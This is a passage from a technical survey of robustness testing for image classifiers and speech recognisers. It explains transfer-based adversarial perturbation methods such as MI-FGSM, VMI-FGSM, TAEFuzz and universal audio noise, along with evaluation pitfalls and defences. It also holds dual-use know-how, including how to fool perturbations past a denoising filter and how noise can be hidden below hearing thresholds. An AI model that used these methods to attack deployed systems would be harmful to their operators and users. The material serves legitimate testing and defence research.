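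Dong and colleagues call this overfitting. The single step assumes that the network is roughly linear, so it often misses errors even on the surrogate. The small steps follow every local slope and can end in a pocket of errors that only the surrogate has. To avoid such pockets, their method, MI-FGSM (momentum iterative fast gradient sign method), carries over part of the direction from earlier steps:

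gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y is the correct label and J is the surrogate's loss. The gradient ∇J contains one number for each pixel value, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The factor μ sets how much of the old direction each step keeps. The step size α is the total limit ε divided by the number of steps, so with a limit of 16 and ten steps, each pixel value changes by 1.6 per step.

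Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 5, then 4, then −3. Without momentum, the value rises twice and falls once. With momentum (μ = 1), the accumulated gradient is 5, then 9, then 6, so the value rises all three times. A single negative gradient no longer reverses the change, but several in a row would. With momentum, the success rate on Inception-v4 rose to 48.8%, while the rate on the surrogate stayed at 100%.

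Dong and colleagues also changed how surrogates are combined, by averaging their logits (the scores before conversion into probabilities). They found that this worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses.

### Variance tuning

Momentum uses only gradients from the search's own path, so an unusual slope on that path can still mislead it. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, add information from nearby pictures. They make N noisy copies of the current picture and compute

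V(xₜ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇J(xₜ + rᵢ, y) − ∇J(xₜ, y)

where rᵢ is random noise. They call V the gradient variance, although it is a difference between two gradients and not a variance in the usual sense. In the next step, it corrects the new gradient:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇J(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ₋₁)) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ₋₁)‖₁

The corrected gradient is close to the average over the noisy copies. It would equal that average exactly if V came from the current picture instead of the previous step. The averaging reduces the influence of a slope that exists at only one point.

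In Wang and He's test, this method, VMI-FGSM, raised the success rate of images made on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%. Against three networks with adversarial training, the rates rose from 6.2–13.1% to 17.5–32.8%. VMI-FGSM takes more computing time, because with 20 noisy copies and ten steps it needs about 210 gradients per picture, while MI-FGSM needs ten.

A tester can resize, shift or scale the picture before computing the gradient, instead of adding noise. Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2022), in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, trained a network to choose a combination of such changes for each picture. They found that scaling helped most and geometric changes helped more than colour changes.

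### How TAEFuzz makes a test image

Ji, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TAEFuzz*, turn these methods into a testing tool for image classifiers. They argue that VMI-FGSM draws all its noisy copies from one fixed radius, so the copies produce similar gradients and the search can still get stuck. TAEFuzz uses six radii. Its untargeted search works as follows:

```
ranges = the permitted range of each pixel value
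repeat 10 times:
    for each of 6 radii:
        make 10 noisy copies of the current image
        compute the surrogate's gradient for each copy
        scale each gradient to a total size of 1
        average the 10 gradients and scale the average to a total size of 1
    average the 6 results and add them to the momentum
    move each pixel value one step in the direction of the momentum
    pull each pixel value back into its permitted range
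```

For one radius r, with noise pⱼ added to copy j, the average is

nᵣ = (1/10) · Σⱼ ∇J(x + pⱼ, y) / ‖∇J(x + pⱼ, y)‖₁

and the direction for the step is

n = (1/6) · Σᵣ nᵣ / ‖nᵣ‖₁

The scaling stops a few steep gradients from dominating the average. Suppose two copies of a two-pixel image have gradients of (90, 10) and (−2, −8). Their plain average is (44, 1), so the search would raise both pixels. After scaling, the gradients are (0.9, 0.1) and (−0.2, −0.8), with an average of (0.35, −0.35), so the search raises the first pixel and lowers the second. Each radius's average is also scaled, because the gradients of copies made with a large radius tend to point in different directions and partly cancel, which would otherwise give that radius less weight.

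With six radii, ten copies and ten steps, TAEFuzz computes 600 surrogate gradients for each image. It doesn't query the system under test during this process, although Ji and colleagues first select seeds that the system labels correctly. TAEFuzz keeps no queue and gets all its feedback from the surrogate, so it resembles an adversarial attack more than the fuzzers described earlier. Relying on the surrogate also makes it suitable for a sealed test set, since a public agency could compute the images once and use them on every bidder's classifier.

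For targeted tests, Ji and colleagues drop the momentum because they found accumulated gradients pointed less precisely towards the chosen label. They instead use Patch++, which takes the part of a change that exceeds the limit and spreads it over neighbouring pixels.

### Limiting each pixel by its neighbours

An L∞ limit allows the same change everywhere, although people notice noise in a clear sky more easily than along the edge of a roof. TAEFuzz can therefore restrict each pixel to the range between its darkest and brightest neighbours in the original image. Consider a smooth 3 by 3 patch:

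```
118  120  123
119  121  125
118  122  126
```

The eight neighbours of the central pixel range from 118 to 126. The pixel starts at 121 and must stay within that range, so it can fall by up to 3 or rise by up to 5. An ordinary limit of 16 in either direction would allow any value from 105 to 137. If the pixel and its neighbours all had the same value, the pixel could not change.

A patch on an edge leaves more room:

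```
40   44  200
42   60  204
41   45  202
```

The neighbours now range from 40 to 204. A general limit of 32 still applies, which allows the central pixel to lie between 28 and 92. To meet both conditions, the pixel must lie between 40 and 92.

Ji and colleagues chose 32 for this version, twice the usual 16, because the restriction allows so little change in smooth areas. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this version reduced the total change per image (the L1 norm) from about 11,144 to 7,699. LPIPS, a neural network's measure of visible difference, fell from 0.30 to 0.19. The L2 norm hardly changed, and with ResNet-101 as the surrogate it rose slightly, from 24.27 to 24.47, as one would expect when larger changes are concentrated on fewer pixels. All these measures are automatic, so they don't show whether people would still give every image its original label.

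### What the TAEFuzz experiment found

Ji and colleagues tested TAEFuzz on ten convolutional networks, four of them adversarially trained, using 1,000 images from ImageNet and 2,000 from Tiny-ImageNet. They ran the experiment 20 times. The table gives success rates for adversarial images made from ImageNet pictures on Inception-v3. "Transformations" means a combination of resizing, shifting and scaling.

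| Method | General limit | Inception-v4 | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 16 | 44.9% | 6.6–18.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 16 | 71.5% | 17.9–36.7% |
| TAEFuzz without the neighbour limit | 16 | 90.4% | 46.7–72.3% |
| TAEFuzz with the neighbour limit | 32 | 83.7% | 29.4–64.5% |
| MI-FGSM with transformations | 16 | 85.3% | 46.7–65.1% |
| VMI-FGSM with transformations | 16 | 90.3% | 65.7–80.5% |
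| TAEFuzz with transformations | 16 | 95.2% | 83.7–92.8% |
| TAEFuzz with transformations and the neighbour limit | 32 | 87.6% | 73.7–86.2% |

TAEFuzz clearly beats VMI-FGSM when neither uses transformations. It takes about three times as long, roughly in line with its 600 gradients to VMI-FGSM's 210. But no single version of TAEFuzz has both the highest success rates and the best image quality. Adding the neighbour limit lowered success rates by 6.7 percentage points on Inception-v4 and by between 7.8 and 17.6 points on the adversarially trained networks, even with the general limit doubled.

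MI-FGSM with transformations takes less computation than plain TAEFuzz and nearly matches it on three of the four adversarially trained networks. It needs only about 50 gradients per picture if it uses five scaled copies per step, as in Wang and He's settings. A tester with limited computing time should therefore try transformations before adding radii.

Using several surrogates narrows the gap further. With four surrogates and transformations, TAEFuzz fooled the adversarially trained networks 96.0% to 97.4% of the time, and VMI-FGSM fooled them 90.4% to 93.7% of the time. The choice of surrogates seems to matter more than the last refinement of the search. Ji and colleagues saw little benefit from TAEFuzz when they made images on ResNet-101 to test ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, because VMI-FGSM already fooled both more than 93% of the time.

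The abstract's claim that TAEFuzz finds "up to 46.1% more errors" comes from one targeted setting and is a difference in percentage points. With five surrogates, the version with transformations and the neighbour limit made an adversarially trained Inception-v3 return the chosen label for 48.2% of the images, compared with 2.1% for the best competing method, so its success rate was about 23 times as high. These gaps do not apply to the usual untargeted tests, where the competing methods were much stronger.

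### How far the results reach

The 1,000 and 2,000 seeds were pictures that nearly all the networks already labelled correctly. This is sensible for comparing methods, because nearly every error then comes from the perturbation. It also makes the success rate different from a failure rate in use, where pictures have not been altered by a search for the most harmful change.

Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times because TAEFuzz draws its noisy copies at random, and they found significant differences between methods. This rules out lucky noise as the explanation, but the same ranking might not hold for different photographs or classifiers. The ten networks are also old, with designs or training methods from about 2015 to 2018, and Ji and colleagues leave vision transformers to future work.

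The TAEFuzz paper did not directly compare TAEFuzz with coverage-guided fuzzers. It relied instead on the earlier CAGFuzz study, which had found that the simple iterative gradient method revealed more errors than DeepHunter and DeepXplore.

### A filter for perturbed images

Ji and colleagues also built a defence, SwinD, which removes noise from a picture before the classifier receives it, so the classifier stays unchanged. SwinD uses SwinIR, an existing neural network for restoring images.

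To train it cheaply, they made only 1,000 adversarial images and used their perturbations to alter 9,000 ordinary ones. For each new training image, they picked two perturbations, d₁ and d₂, and added a mixture of them to an ordinary picture x:

x̃ = x + φ · d₁ + (1 − φ) · d₂

The number φ sets how much each of the two perturbations contributes to the mix. If one raises a pixel by 10, the other lowers it by 6 and φ is 0.5, the pixel rises by 2. SwinIR then learned to recover the clean images.

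With SwinD in place, accuracy stayed above 85% on untargeted images made on one surrogate, above 70% on images made on several, and close to 100% on targeted images. The filter lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet validation images by 0.08 percentage points. The four other filters in the comparison lowered it by 4.11 to 10.26 points.

These results are good for a filter of this kind, but the test was narrow because the training perturbations came from TAEFuzz with transformations and several surrogates, and the test perturbations came from closely related methods. A tester who knows about the filter could also put a copy of it in front of the surrogate and compute gradients through both. A developer who wants to check the defence should try this, because a perturbation that still fools the surrogate after filtering may also fool the real system.

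### Choosing a surrogate

In the experiments so far, the tester has a surrogate trained on similar pictures. TranFuzz is a tool for testers who have neither the model nor its training data. It adapts a surrogate by reducing the difference between the features of the tester's pictures and those of pictures from the system's own domain, then uses fuzzing to make faint perturbations. Its success rate was above 68% in a real-world test.

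The *TIAFuzz* repository by Yunhelee changes the surrogate's training in another way, through distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. It then uses momentum to make sparse perturbations, which alter only some of the pixels. The code pairs four ways of making test images with both an ordinary and a distilled ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This design is useful because it can separate the effect of the surrogate from that of the search. However, the repository lists no success rates, so it provides no evidence that TIAFuzz works better than TranFuzz or TAEFuzz.

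Adversarially training a surrogate has a large effect on how well its images transfer to other models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers. In a smaller comparison, they perturbed pictures using eight surrogates and tested the pictures on 16 larger models. The table gives the average accuracy of the 16 models on 2,000 pictures, so a lower figure means better transfer.

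| Surrogate | Tested models with ordinary training | Tested models with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarial training | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The pictures were a random sample that was not limited to ones the models already labelled correctly, so some of the errors have nothing to do with the perturbation. This affects both rows equally, so it cannot explain why adversarially trained surrogates did better in both columns. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different models to rely on similar features. TAEFuzz made all its images on ordinarily trained networks, but a tester who expects the target to be adversarially trained should use at least one adversarially trained surrogate.

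### Transfer to vision transformers

Adversarial images made on a convolutional surrogate fool vision transformers much less often than they fool other convolutional networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested many methods under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16. The table gives success rates for three methods on two convolutional networks and two transformers. The gradient relevance attack is a newer method that also uses gradients from neighbouring pictures.

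| Method | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| Gradient relevance attack | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

VMI-FGSM therefore keeps its advantage over MI-FGSM on transformers, but its success rate on ViT is less than half its rate on VGG-16. TAEFuzz's extra radii might also help, but its 90.4% on Inception-v4 doesn't predict how well it would do on ViT.

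*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that pictures made on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 much less often than pictures made on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025), pictures made on the transformer ViT-B fooled six convolutional networks 84.3% of the time on average, compared with 50.9% for pictures made with plain momentum. In *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025), pictures made on Swin-T fooled ResNet-50 85.2% of the time and ViT-B/16 85.4%, and the same method also worked on several vision-language models. A tester who doesn't know the system's design would therefore do better with a transformer as the surrogate than with a ResNet, and better still with both.

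Wang and colleagues found that some newer attack methods did worse than established ones when all ran under the same conditions, and they suspect that earlier comparisons were unfair. Their success rate counts every wrong label, including any that the model would have given to the unaltered picture. On one adversarially trained model, the rate was 39.7% with plain iterative steps and 41.9% with VMI-FGSM, a stronger method. The difference is so small that many of these errors may have had nothing to do with the perturbation. Testers can check this by also sending the unaltered pictures, which takes one more query per picture.

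A low success rate can also make a model look more robust than it is, because a different attack may find many more errors. On ViT, MI-FGSM caused errors on 14.5% of the pictures, while the gradient relevance attack caused errors on 46.3% with the same surrogate, pictures and limit.

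## Altering recorded speech to test recognisers

Testers of speech recognisers often do not need a surrogate. People can understand speech on a poor telephone line, in an echoing station or at one and a half times the normal speed, and they expect recognisers to do the same. If a change leaves the words clear to listeners, the original transcript still applies. Applying ten such changes to each of 100 transcribed recordings therefore gives a tester 1,000 new tests with known answers.

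### Where each change acts

Many recognisers work with 16,000 measurements of the sound per second. Software cuts these into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long, so each frame holds 400 measurements. A discrete Fourier transform then splits the frame into pure tones:

fₖ = Σₙ xₙ · e^(−2πi·k·n/N)

xₙ is measurement n in the frame, N is the number of measurements, and the size of fₖ shows how strong tone k is. With these figures, neighbouring tones are 40 Hz apart. The software adds up the energy in each of several dozen pitch bands and takes the logarithm of each total, which gives one column of the log-mel spectrogram. The neural network turns the columns into text. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, by Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, describes how some systems first filter out noise and high pitches, because most of the frequencies in speech lie between 300 and 3,000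 Hz.

| Change | What the tester does to the waveform | Effect on the spectrogram |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Adds another sound, such as traffic | Faint parts of the speech disappear under the noise |
| Speed | Shortens or stretches the recording at the same pitch | Each sound fills fewer or more columns |
| Pitch | Raises or lowers the voice at the same speed | Energy moves to higher or lower bands |
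| Room echo | Adds later, weaker copies of the sound | Each sound smears into the following columns |
| Weak components | Removes the faintest tones | Faint areas become empty |
| Masked sounds | Alters quiet tones close in pitch to a loud one | Values change in the bands beside the loud tone |

Quiet changes can affect the network because its input, the spectrogram, uses a logarithmic scale. If the energy in a band falls from 2 to 1, the spectrogram value drops by as much as if the energy had fallen from 1,000 to 500, though a listener may notice only the second change.

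Testers usually state the strength of added noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 · log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels the two have equal power. The tester can use bisection to find the level at which the transcript first goes wrong, as with fog in pictures. A simple echo needs two settings, the delay and the strength of the copy. A delay of 1,600 measurements and a strength of 0.4 repeat everything a tenth of a second later at 40% of its amplitude. Real rooms produce thousands of overlapping echoes, so testers often use the measured response of a room instead.

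All of these changes can also make words impossible to identify. The difference between "s" and "f" lies mostly at high frequencies, so a filter that removes everything above 3,000 Hz can make "sail" sound like "fail". "Fail" is then a reasonable transcription, and reporting it as an error would be a false alarm.

### Comparing transcripts before and after a change

The simplest metamorphic test transcribes the original and altered recordings with the same recogniser and requires the two texts to match after normalisation. ASRTest (2022) applies this test using alterations that imitate conditions of use. It chooses recordings for further work by Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities that the recogniser gives to the possible outputs. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an impurity of 0.18, and two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.5, so a high value means the recogniser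 was undecided. A customer who receives only text can still compare the transcripts but cannot calculate the impurity, because that requires the probabilities.

As with any metamorphic relation, an error that occurs in both transcripts goes unnoticed, and a mismatch does not show which transcript is wrong.

*AequeVox* (2021) uses the same kind of relation to look for unfair treatment. The tool applies eight transformations, including added noise, dropped pieces of sound and filters, and it needs no reference transcripts. For each group of speakers it measures how much a transformation degrades the recogniser's output, then compares the groups. In simplified form, with L_A as the average loss for group A and L_B as the average loss for group B, it reports a fairness violation when

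L_A − L_B > τ

where τ is a tolerance that the tester sets. Suppose noise changes 30% of the words for non-native speakers and 18% for native speakers. The gap is 12 percentage points, so a tolerance of 10 points produces a violation and a tolerance of 15 does not.

Because the test compares how much accuracy each group loses when the recordings are altered, it can miss a group that the recogniser already serves badly. If the word error rate rises from 5% to 15% for one group and from 30% to 40% for another, both increases are ten points and the tool reports nothing. A tester who has reference transcripts should therefore also compare the error rates on the unaltered recordings.

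In tests of three commercial recognisers, *AequeVox* found 109% more violations for non-native than for native English speakers, 156.9% more for Nigerian than for UK Midlands speakers, and 528.5% more (over six times as many) for women than for men. A violation means only that a gap exceeded the tolerance, so these percentages don't measure how many more words the recognisers got wrong for one group than for another.

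The samples were also very small, with 4 to 32 clips in each dataset. In a group of four clips, one recording that loses all its words raises the group's average loss by 25 percentage points. A difference in microphones or sentences could produce the same gap as a difference in accent. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use another collection of recordings to show how comparisons between groups can lead to wrong conclusions, and recommend accounting for as many variables as the data include. By that standard, the percentages from *AequeVox* are too uncertain to measure unfairness, but they are a reason to collect more recordings from these groups.

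The researchers also asked people how easy the altered speech was to understand. Of the simulated conditions, 82.9% scored above seven out of ten, and the lowest score was 6.78. Such ratings are quick to collect, but a listener can find a recording clear and still hear "fifteen" as "fifty". Asking listeners to write down the words is a stricter check on whether the transcript still applies.

### Removing the faintest parts of speech

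Abdullah and colleagues looked for changes to a recording that would affect many recognisers without being tailored to any one. They reasoned that recognisers use different networks but turn a waveform into features in much the same way. Their method splits a recording into components, deletes the weakest and rebuilds the sound from the rest.

Suppose a short piece of speech has four tones with strengths of 10, 6, 1 and 0.5. A threshold of 2 removes the last two. Energy is proportional to the square of the strength, so this removes 1.25 of 137.25 units of energy, or less than 1%. A listener will probably not notice that the tones are gone, but in the spectrogram the affected bands drop from a low value to zero.

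The researchers split the sound using either the Fourier transform or singular spectrum analysis, which derives its components from the recording itself and can put several frequencies in each one. They used bisection to find the mildest effective threshold, which took at most 15 queries per recording, compared with hundreds for the image fuzzer DeepSearch.

The researchers tested five recognisers on recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. These were two Google services (one designed for telephone calls), Facebook's Wit, DeepSpeech-1 and Sphinx, an older system that relies little on neural networks. With enough distortion, all five mistranscribed at least 85% of the words while the researchers judged the speech to be still intelligible. The Google telephone service withstood the most distortion, possibly because Google trained it on noisy calls.

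For comparison, white noise was added to 100 recordings of single words. One Google service got only 35% wrong, although an automatic measure of call quality rated the recordings just 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5. Randomly dropping pieces of the sound caused more errors, up to 71%, but the quality score was again low, at 1.7. This supports the idea that what is removed matters more than how much the sound is degraded.

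The limit on distortion is less convincing. Abdullah and colleagues measured distortion by the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two waveforms, and set the limit at the average error introduced by a common mobile phone codec (the software that compresses calls). But this measure does not closely match what listeners hear. Delaying a recording by a thousandth of a second can produce a large error with no audible effect, while a brief click in the middle of a consonant may produce a small error but make the word hard to understand.

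#### One sound out of a sentence

The researchers also altered single phonemes in 240 recorded sentences, deleting half of the components over about 31 milliseconds. Vowels were the most vulnerable when the researchers used the Fourier transform. "Then the choreographer must arbitrate" became "Democrat ographer must arbitrate", and Wit transcribed "masquerade parties tax one's imagination" as the single word "stop".

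One damaged sound can affect later words because many recognisers use the text so far to predict what comes next. Abdullah and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. The average was 0.36 for Wit and 0.78 for the ordinary Google service. They estimate that one damaged phoneme spoils about seven in ten words for Wit and two in ten for Google. Word error rate would have been a better choice for testing, because cosine similarity ignores word order and gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" a perfect score of 1.

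Some altered recordings produced no text. In a separate experiment, Google returned empty transcripts for 20% of 266 sentences. A tester should keep these in the results if listeners can still make out the words, since an empty transcript has a word error rate of 100% and a dictation user would notice it.

#### What listeners heard

To check that the words remained clear, the researchers had 61 people listen to a one-minute conversation by telephone and write it down. Some parts had been altered. Average accuracy was 98% for the unaltered parts and 90% for the altered ones. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the alteration had no effect, was 0.024. This was above the researchers' threshold of 0.01, so they called the difference not significant.

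The alteration may still have made a difference despite that result. The result would have counted as significant at the more usual threshold of 0.05, and the drop of eight percentage points is large enough to matter for an oracle. If one in ten listeners no longer hears the original words, some of the reported failures will be false alarms. The test also used connected conversation, in which people can guess a damaged word from its neighbours. They cannot do this with a single word such as "light", so the result is weaker evidence about the 1,000 isolated words.

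The recognisers in this study are all several years old, so their success rates should not be assumed to apply to current systems. The test is still useful because audio compression also discards components of sound that people hardly notice. A company that transcribes compressed calls could compare this method with the real codec to see whether both cause errors on the same words.

### Changes behind louder sounds

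A loud tone makes quieter tones of similar pitch hard to hear, an effect called frequency masking. Wu and Rajan's SPAT framework, presented in *Catch Me If You Can* (2022), uses this effect to make test recordings without access to the recogniser's internals. Its psychoacoustic model predicts how loud a sound at each pitch must be before people hear it alongside the rest of the recording. SPAT keeps its changes below that level and can restrict them to selected frames.

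Suppose a vowel contains a strong tone at 1,000 Hz, and the model predicts that listeners will hear nothing at 1,200 Hz below 40 decibels. If the recording has a tone of 20 decibels at 1,200 Hz, the tester can raise it to 35. Listeners should not hear the difference, but that band of the logarithmic spectrogram rises by 15 decibels.

Wu and Rajan tested three generation techniques on three recognisers and two collections of recordings. They measured word error rate, similarity to the original sound, success rate on each recogniser and how often a defence detected the altered recordings. They report that the altered recordings worked across recognisers, changed the transcripts significantly and were hard to detect. These results make the method attractive for comparing several recognisers with one set of tests.

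Masking gives a better limit than mean squared error because it allows more change where people are less likely to hear it, much as TAEFuzz allows larger changes along edges in an image. But a psychoacoustic model describes typical hearing in good listening conditions. Someone with cheap headphones or hearing loss may hear the recording differently, so people should still listen to a sample of the tests.

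### Why transfer is harder in speech

Image perturbations made on one convolutional network often fool another, but this kind of transfer has worked less well for speech. Abdullah and colleagues note that earlier gradient-based methods had only limited success on recognisers other than the one they were built on, and that ordinary outside noise could undo their effect.

Several differences between the two tasks probably contribute. Most image classifiers receive nearly the same grid of pixels from a picture, while speech recognisers may filter the sound and compute different features before passing them to their networks. This processing can remove a perturbation that depends on exact values. A classifier also makes a single choice, whereas a recogniser produces a series of tokens and can use its knowledge of language to repair a damaged word. If noise makes "kitchen" unclear in "turn on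 the light in the kitchen", the rest of the sentence narrows the possibilities.

*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), a later study led by Abdullah, examined the stages of a recogniser separately. It identified six factors that affect transfer: the type of input, the use of a particular set of compressed sound features, recurrent layers, the type of output, the size of the vocabulary and the length of the sequence. These findings concern targeted perturbations. Untargeted ones should transfer more easily, as they do for images, although the same differences between systems will still limit their transfer.

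ZQ-Attack (2024) is evidence that the limits are not fixed. It makes perturbations on several different types of surrogate without querying the system under test, yet it reports success against commercial services. Some of this research hides commands in recordings, which is a matter for security specialists and more than an untargeted test requires. Testers can still learn from the choice of surrogates. Three versions of Whisper share most of their design, so a tester would do better to combine Whisper with a recogniser that maps sound directly to characters and one built on a large language model. The same reasoning applies to combining several image classifiers.

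Abdullah and colleagues claim much better transfer for their own method, but their figures are estimates. They first computed the average distortion needed to fool each recogniser. They then counted how many recordings made for recogniser f had at least the average distortion needed for recogniser g:

estimated transfer from f to g = (recordings made for f with distortion ≥ average for g) / (all recordings made for f)

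An estimated 42% of the recordings made for the Google telephone service would also fool Sphinx, and 78% to 87% would fool the other three recognisers. For recordings made on DeepSpeech-1, the estimates ranged from 3% to 31%. The calculation assumes that a recording distorted enough to fool one recogniser will fool any other that needs less distortion. But two recognisers may depend on different parts of the sound, so the same distortion could ruin one transcript and leave the other intact. Confirming that a recording transfers requires playing it to the second recogniser, which takes one query per recording.

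### One noise pattern for every recording

Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, searched for a universal perturbation, a single piece of noise that causes errors in any recording. They were interested in ship-to-ship radio, where nobody knows the next message in advance. The noise lasts four seconds and repeats until it matches the length of the speech.

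They found it with an evolutionary algorithm that sees only transcripts. It starts with 100 random patterns of short noise bursts, which roughly imitate sounds such as "p", "t" and "k" that recognisers often miss. In each generation it keeps the best fifth, combines pieces of them into new patterns and adds random bursts to some. The score of a pattern δ over the training recordings xᵢ is

score(δ) = Σᵢ [CER(xᵢ + δ) − 10 · max(0, E(δ) − α · E(xᵢ))]

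CER is the character error rate, computed like the word error rate but with letters. E is the average energy in the spectrogram, and α sets how loud the noise may be relative to the speech before the score worsens. With ten training recordings and 30 generations, the search needs up to 100 × 10 × 30 = 30,000 transcriptions, and each new test after that needs one.

The table gives results for Wav2Vec2 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Without added noise, the average word error rate was 7.1%. A recording counts as a success if its word error rate exceeds 20%, and the last column gives the highest success rate across ten repetitions.

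| Noise limit (α) | Average word error rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.6% | 40.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.2% | 73.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 86.0% |
| 0.8 | 60.8% | 87.9% |
| 1.0 | 66.7% | 92.6% |

The averages are a better guide than the best of ten results, which a tester who runs the search once cannot count on getting. The noise is also fairly loud. With α at 0.5, it may have half the energy of the speech, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3 decibels.

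Reif and colleagues found that random noise from the algorithm's starting population hardly changed the error rate, and concluded that the evolved pattern exploits weaknesses in the recogniser. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the search, because the starting noise had the same low strength whatever the limit, while the evolved noise could grow much louder. Testers who use the method should also include random bursts with the same energy as the evolved ones, to measure how much the pattern itself contributes.

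Noise evolved on a single recording also caused errors in others. The researchers' claim that it did better than noise evolved on a few recordings is true only of the highest success rates. The average word error rate was 39.5% with one training recording, 48.9% with five, 50.5% with ten and 36.5% with twenty. These results are too uneven to show how many recordings a tester needs. The type of speech seems to matter more, because the noise worked better on 30 synthetic radio messages, which closely resembled one another, than on the audiobooks.

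Nineteen students transcribed eight recordings that Wav2Vec2 had transcribed badly, and they could replay each one. Most said they could understand the speech with little or no effort, although the louder noise gave the students slightly more trouble. They made far fewer errors than Wav2Vec2, so most of its errors on these eight recordings can't be blamed on unintelligible speech.

#### Whisper and the choice of surrogate

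Reif and colleagues also tested the base version of Whisper, one of its smaller versions, and the noise caused far fewer errors than it did in Wav2Vec2. On average, noise evolved on Wav2Vec2 caused more errors in Whisper than noise evolved on Whisper itself, although the latter produced Whisper's worst individual results.

The likely reason is that a robust recogniser gives the search little feedback. If 98 of 100 patterns leave Whisper's transcript unchanged, the algorithm cannot rank those 98 by how close they come to causing an error. Small changes to the audio alter Wav2Vec2's output, so almost every pattern receives a different score.

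This appears to contradict Abdullah and colleagues, who recommend making recordings on the most robust recogniser available, but the two searches are different. The "Kenansville" method adjusts one threshold, and a robust recogniser pushes that threshold higher, which makes the recording harder for other recognisers. The evolutionary search has to set thousands of values under a fixed loudness limit and depends on detailed feedback. A tester making a one-setting change, such as adding echo or background noise, should therefore calibrate it on a robust recogniser, and one searching for a complicated pattern should start with a more sensitive one. Only Reif and colleagues measured the transfer directly, and for just two recognisers.

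Whisper can also return different transcripts for the same recording. In some runs, a pattern that had caused errors in one generation no longer did so in the next. This affects every metamorphic test of such a system, because a mismatch between transcripts may not come from the change to the recording. The tester should transcribe the original several times first. If two of ten runs already disagree with the rest, a single mismatch after adding noise is weak evidence that the noise caused it.

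Reif and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise transcripts of disturbed recordings from the text alone. It flagged 77.25% of them, and 93.08% of the transcripts it flagged came from disturbed recordings. A tester without reference transcripts could use such a classifier to decide which outputs people should check first. However, it detects odd language, so it would probably miss a fluent error such as "the patient does now have chest pain". Recognisers whose decoders have learned a lot about language are especially likely to make such errors.

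## Test speech synthesised from text

Speech synthesis saves the tester from having to collect recordings to alter and have them transcribed to measure a word error rate. The tester picks a sentence such as "turn on the light in the kitchen", uses a synthesiser (text-to-speech software) to turn it into audio and sends the audio to the recogniser. The sentence is the reference transcript. Text is cheap and plentiful, so the tester can also choose sentences with the drug names, street names or commands that matter to the system's users.

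The method assumes that the synthesiser reads the text correctly and clearly. If it reads "Dr Smith" as "drive Smith" and the recogniser returns "drive Smith", the recogniser is right and the reported failure is a false alarm. Testing tools therefore expand abbreviations and write out numbers before synthesis, but this doesn't prevent mispronounced names or unclear word endings.

### Using other recognisers as a check

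*CrossASR* (Asyrofi, Thung and colleagues, 2020) uses differential testing to filter out bad audio. The tool sends each synthetic recording to several recognisers and compares their normalised transcripts with the original text. If the system under test returns the text, it passes. If it returns something else and at least one other recogniser returns the text, the tool records a failure. If every recogniser is wrong, the case is undecided, because the synthesiser may be at fault.

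Suppose recogniser A is the system under test, and B and C are the references:

| Text | A | B | C | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close the front door | correct | correct | correct | pass |
| the train leaves at nine | the train leaves at night | correct | the trains leave at nine | failure |
| she paid the toll | correct | she paid the tole | she paid a toll | pass |
| the officers went home | the offices went home | the offices went home | the officer went home | undecided |

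A has one failure, two passes and one undecided case. If the tester removes B, no recogniser transcribes the second sentence correctly, so A's failure becomes undecided and its failure count falls to zero, although A still makes the same mistake.

The researchers ran the tool on 20,000 English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, with four recognisers and four synthesisers. It recorded 13,572 failures with Google's synthesiser, 13,071 with ResponsiveVoice, 5,911 with Festival and 1,064 with Espeak. Poor synthetic speech leads to fewer recorded failures under this rule, because all four recognisers tend to mistranscribe speech that is hard to understand, and the tool excludes those cases.

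In a manual check of a sample of failures, 96.96% were genuine, meaning that people could understand the audio but the recogniser got it wrong. This is good evidence that the filter removes unintelligible speech, but it doesn't show that the recogniser would make the same mistakes with a human speaker.

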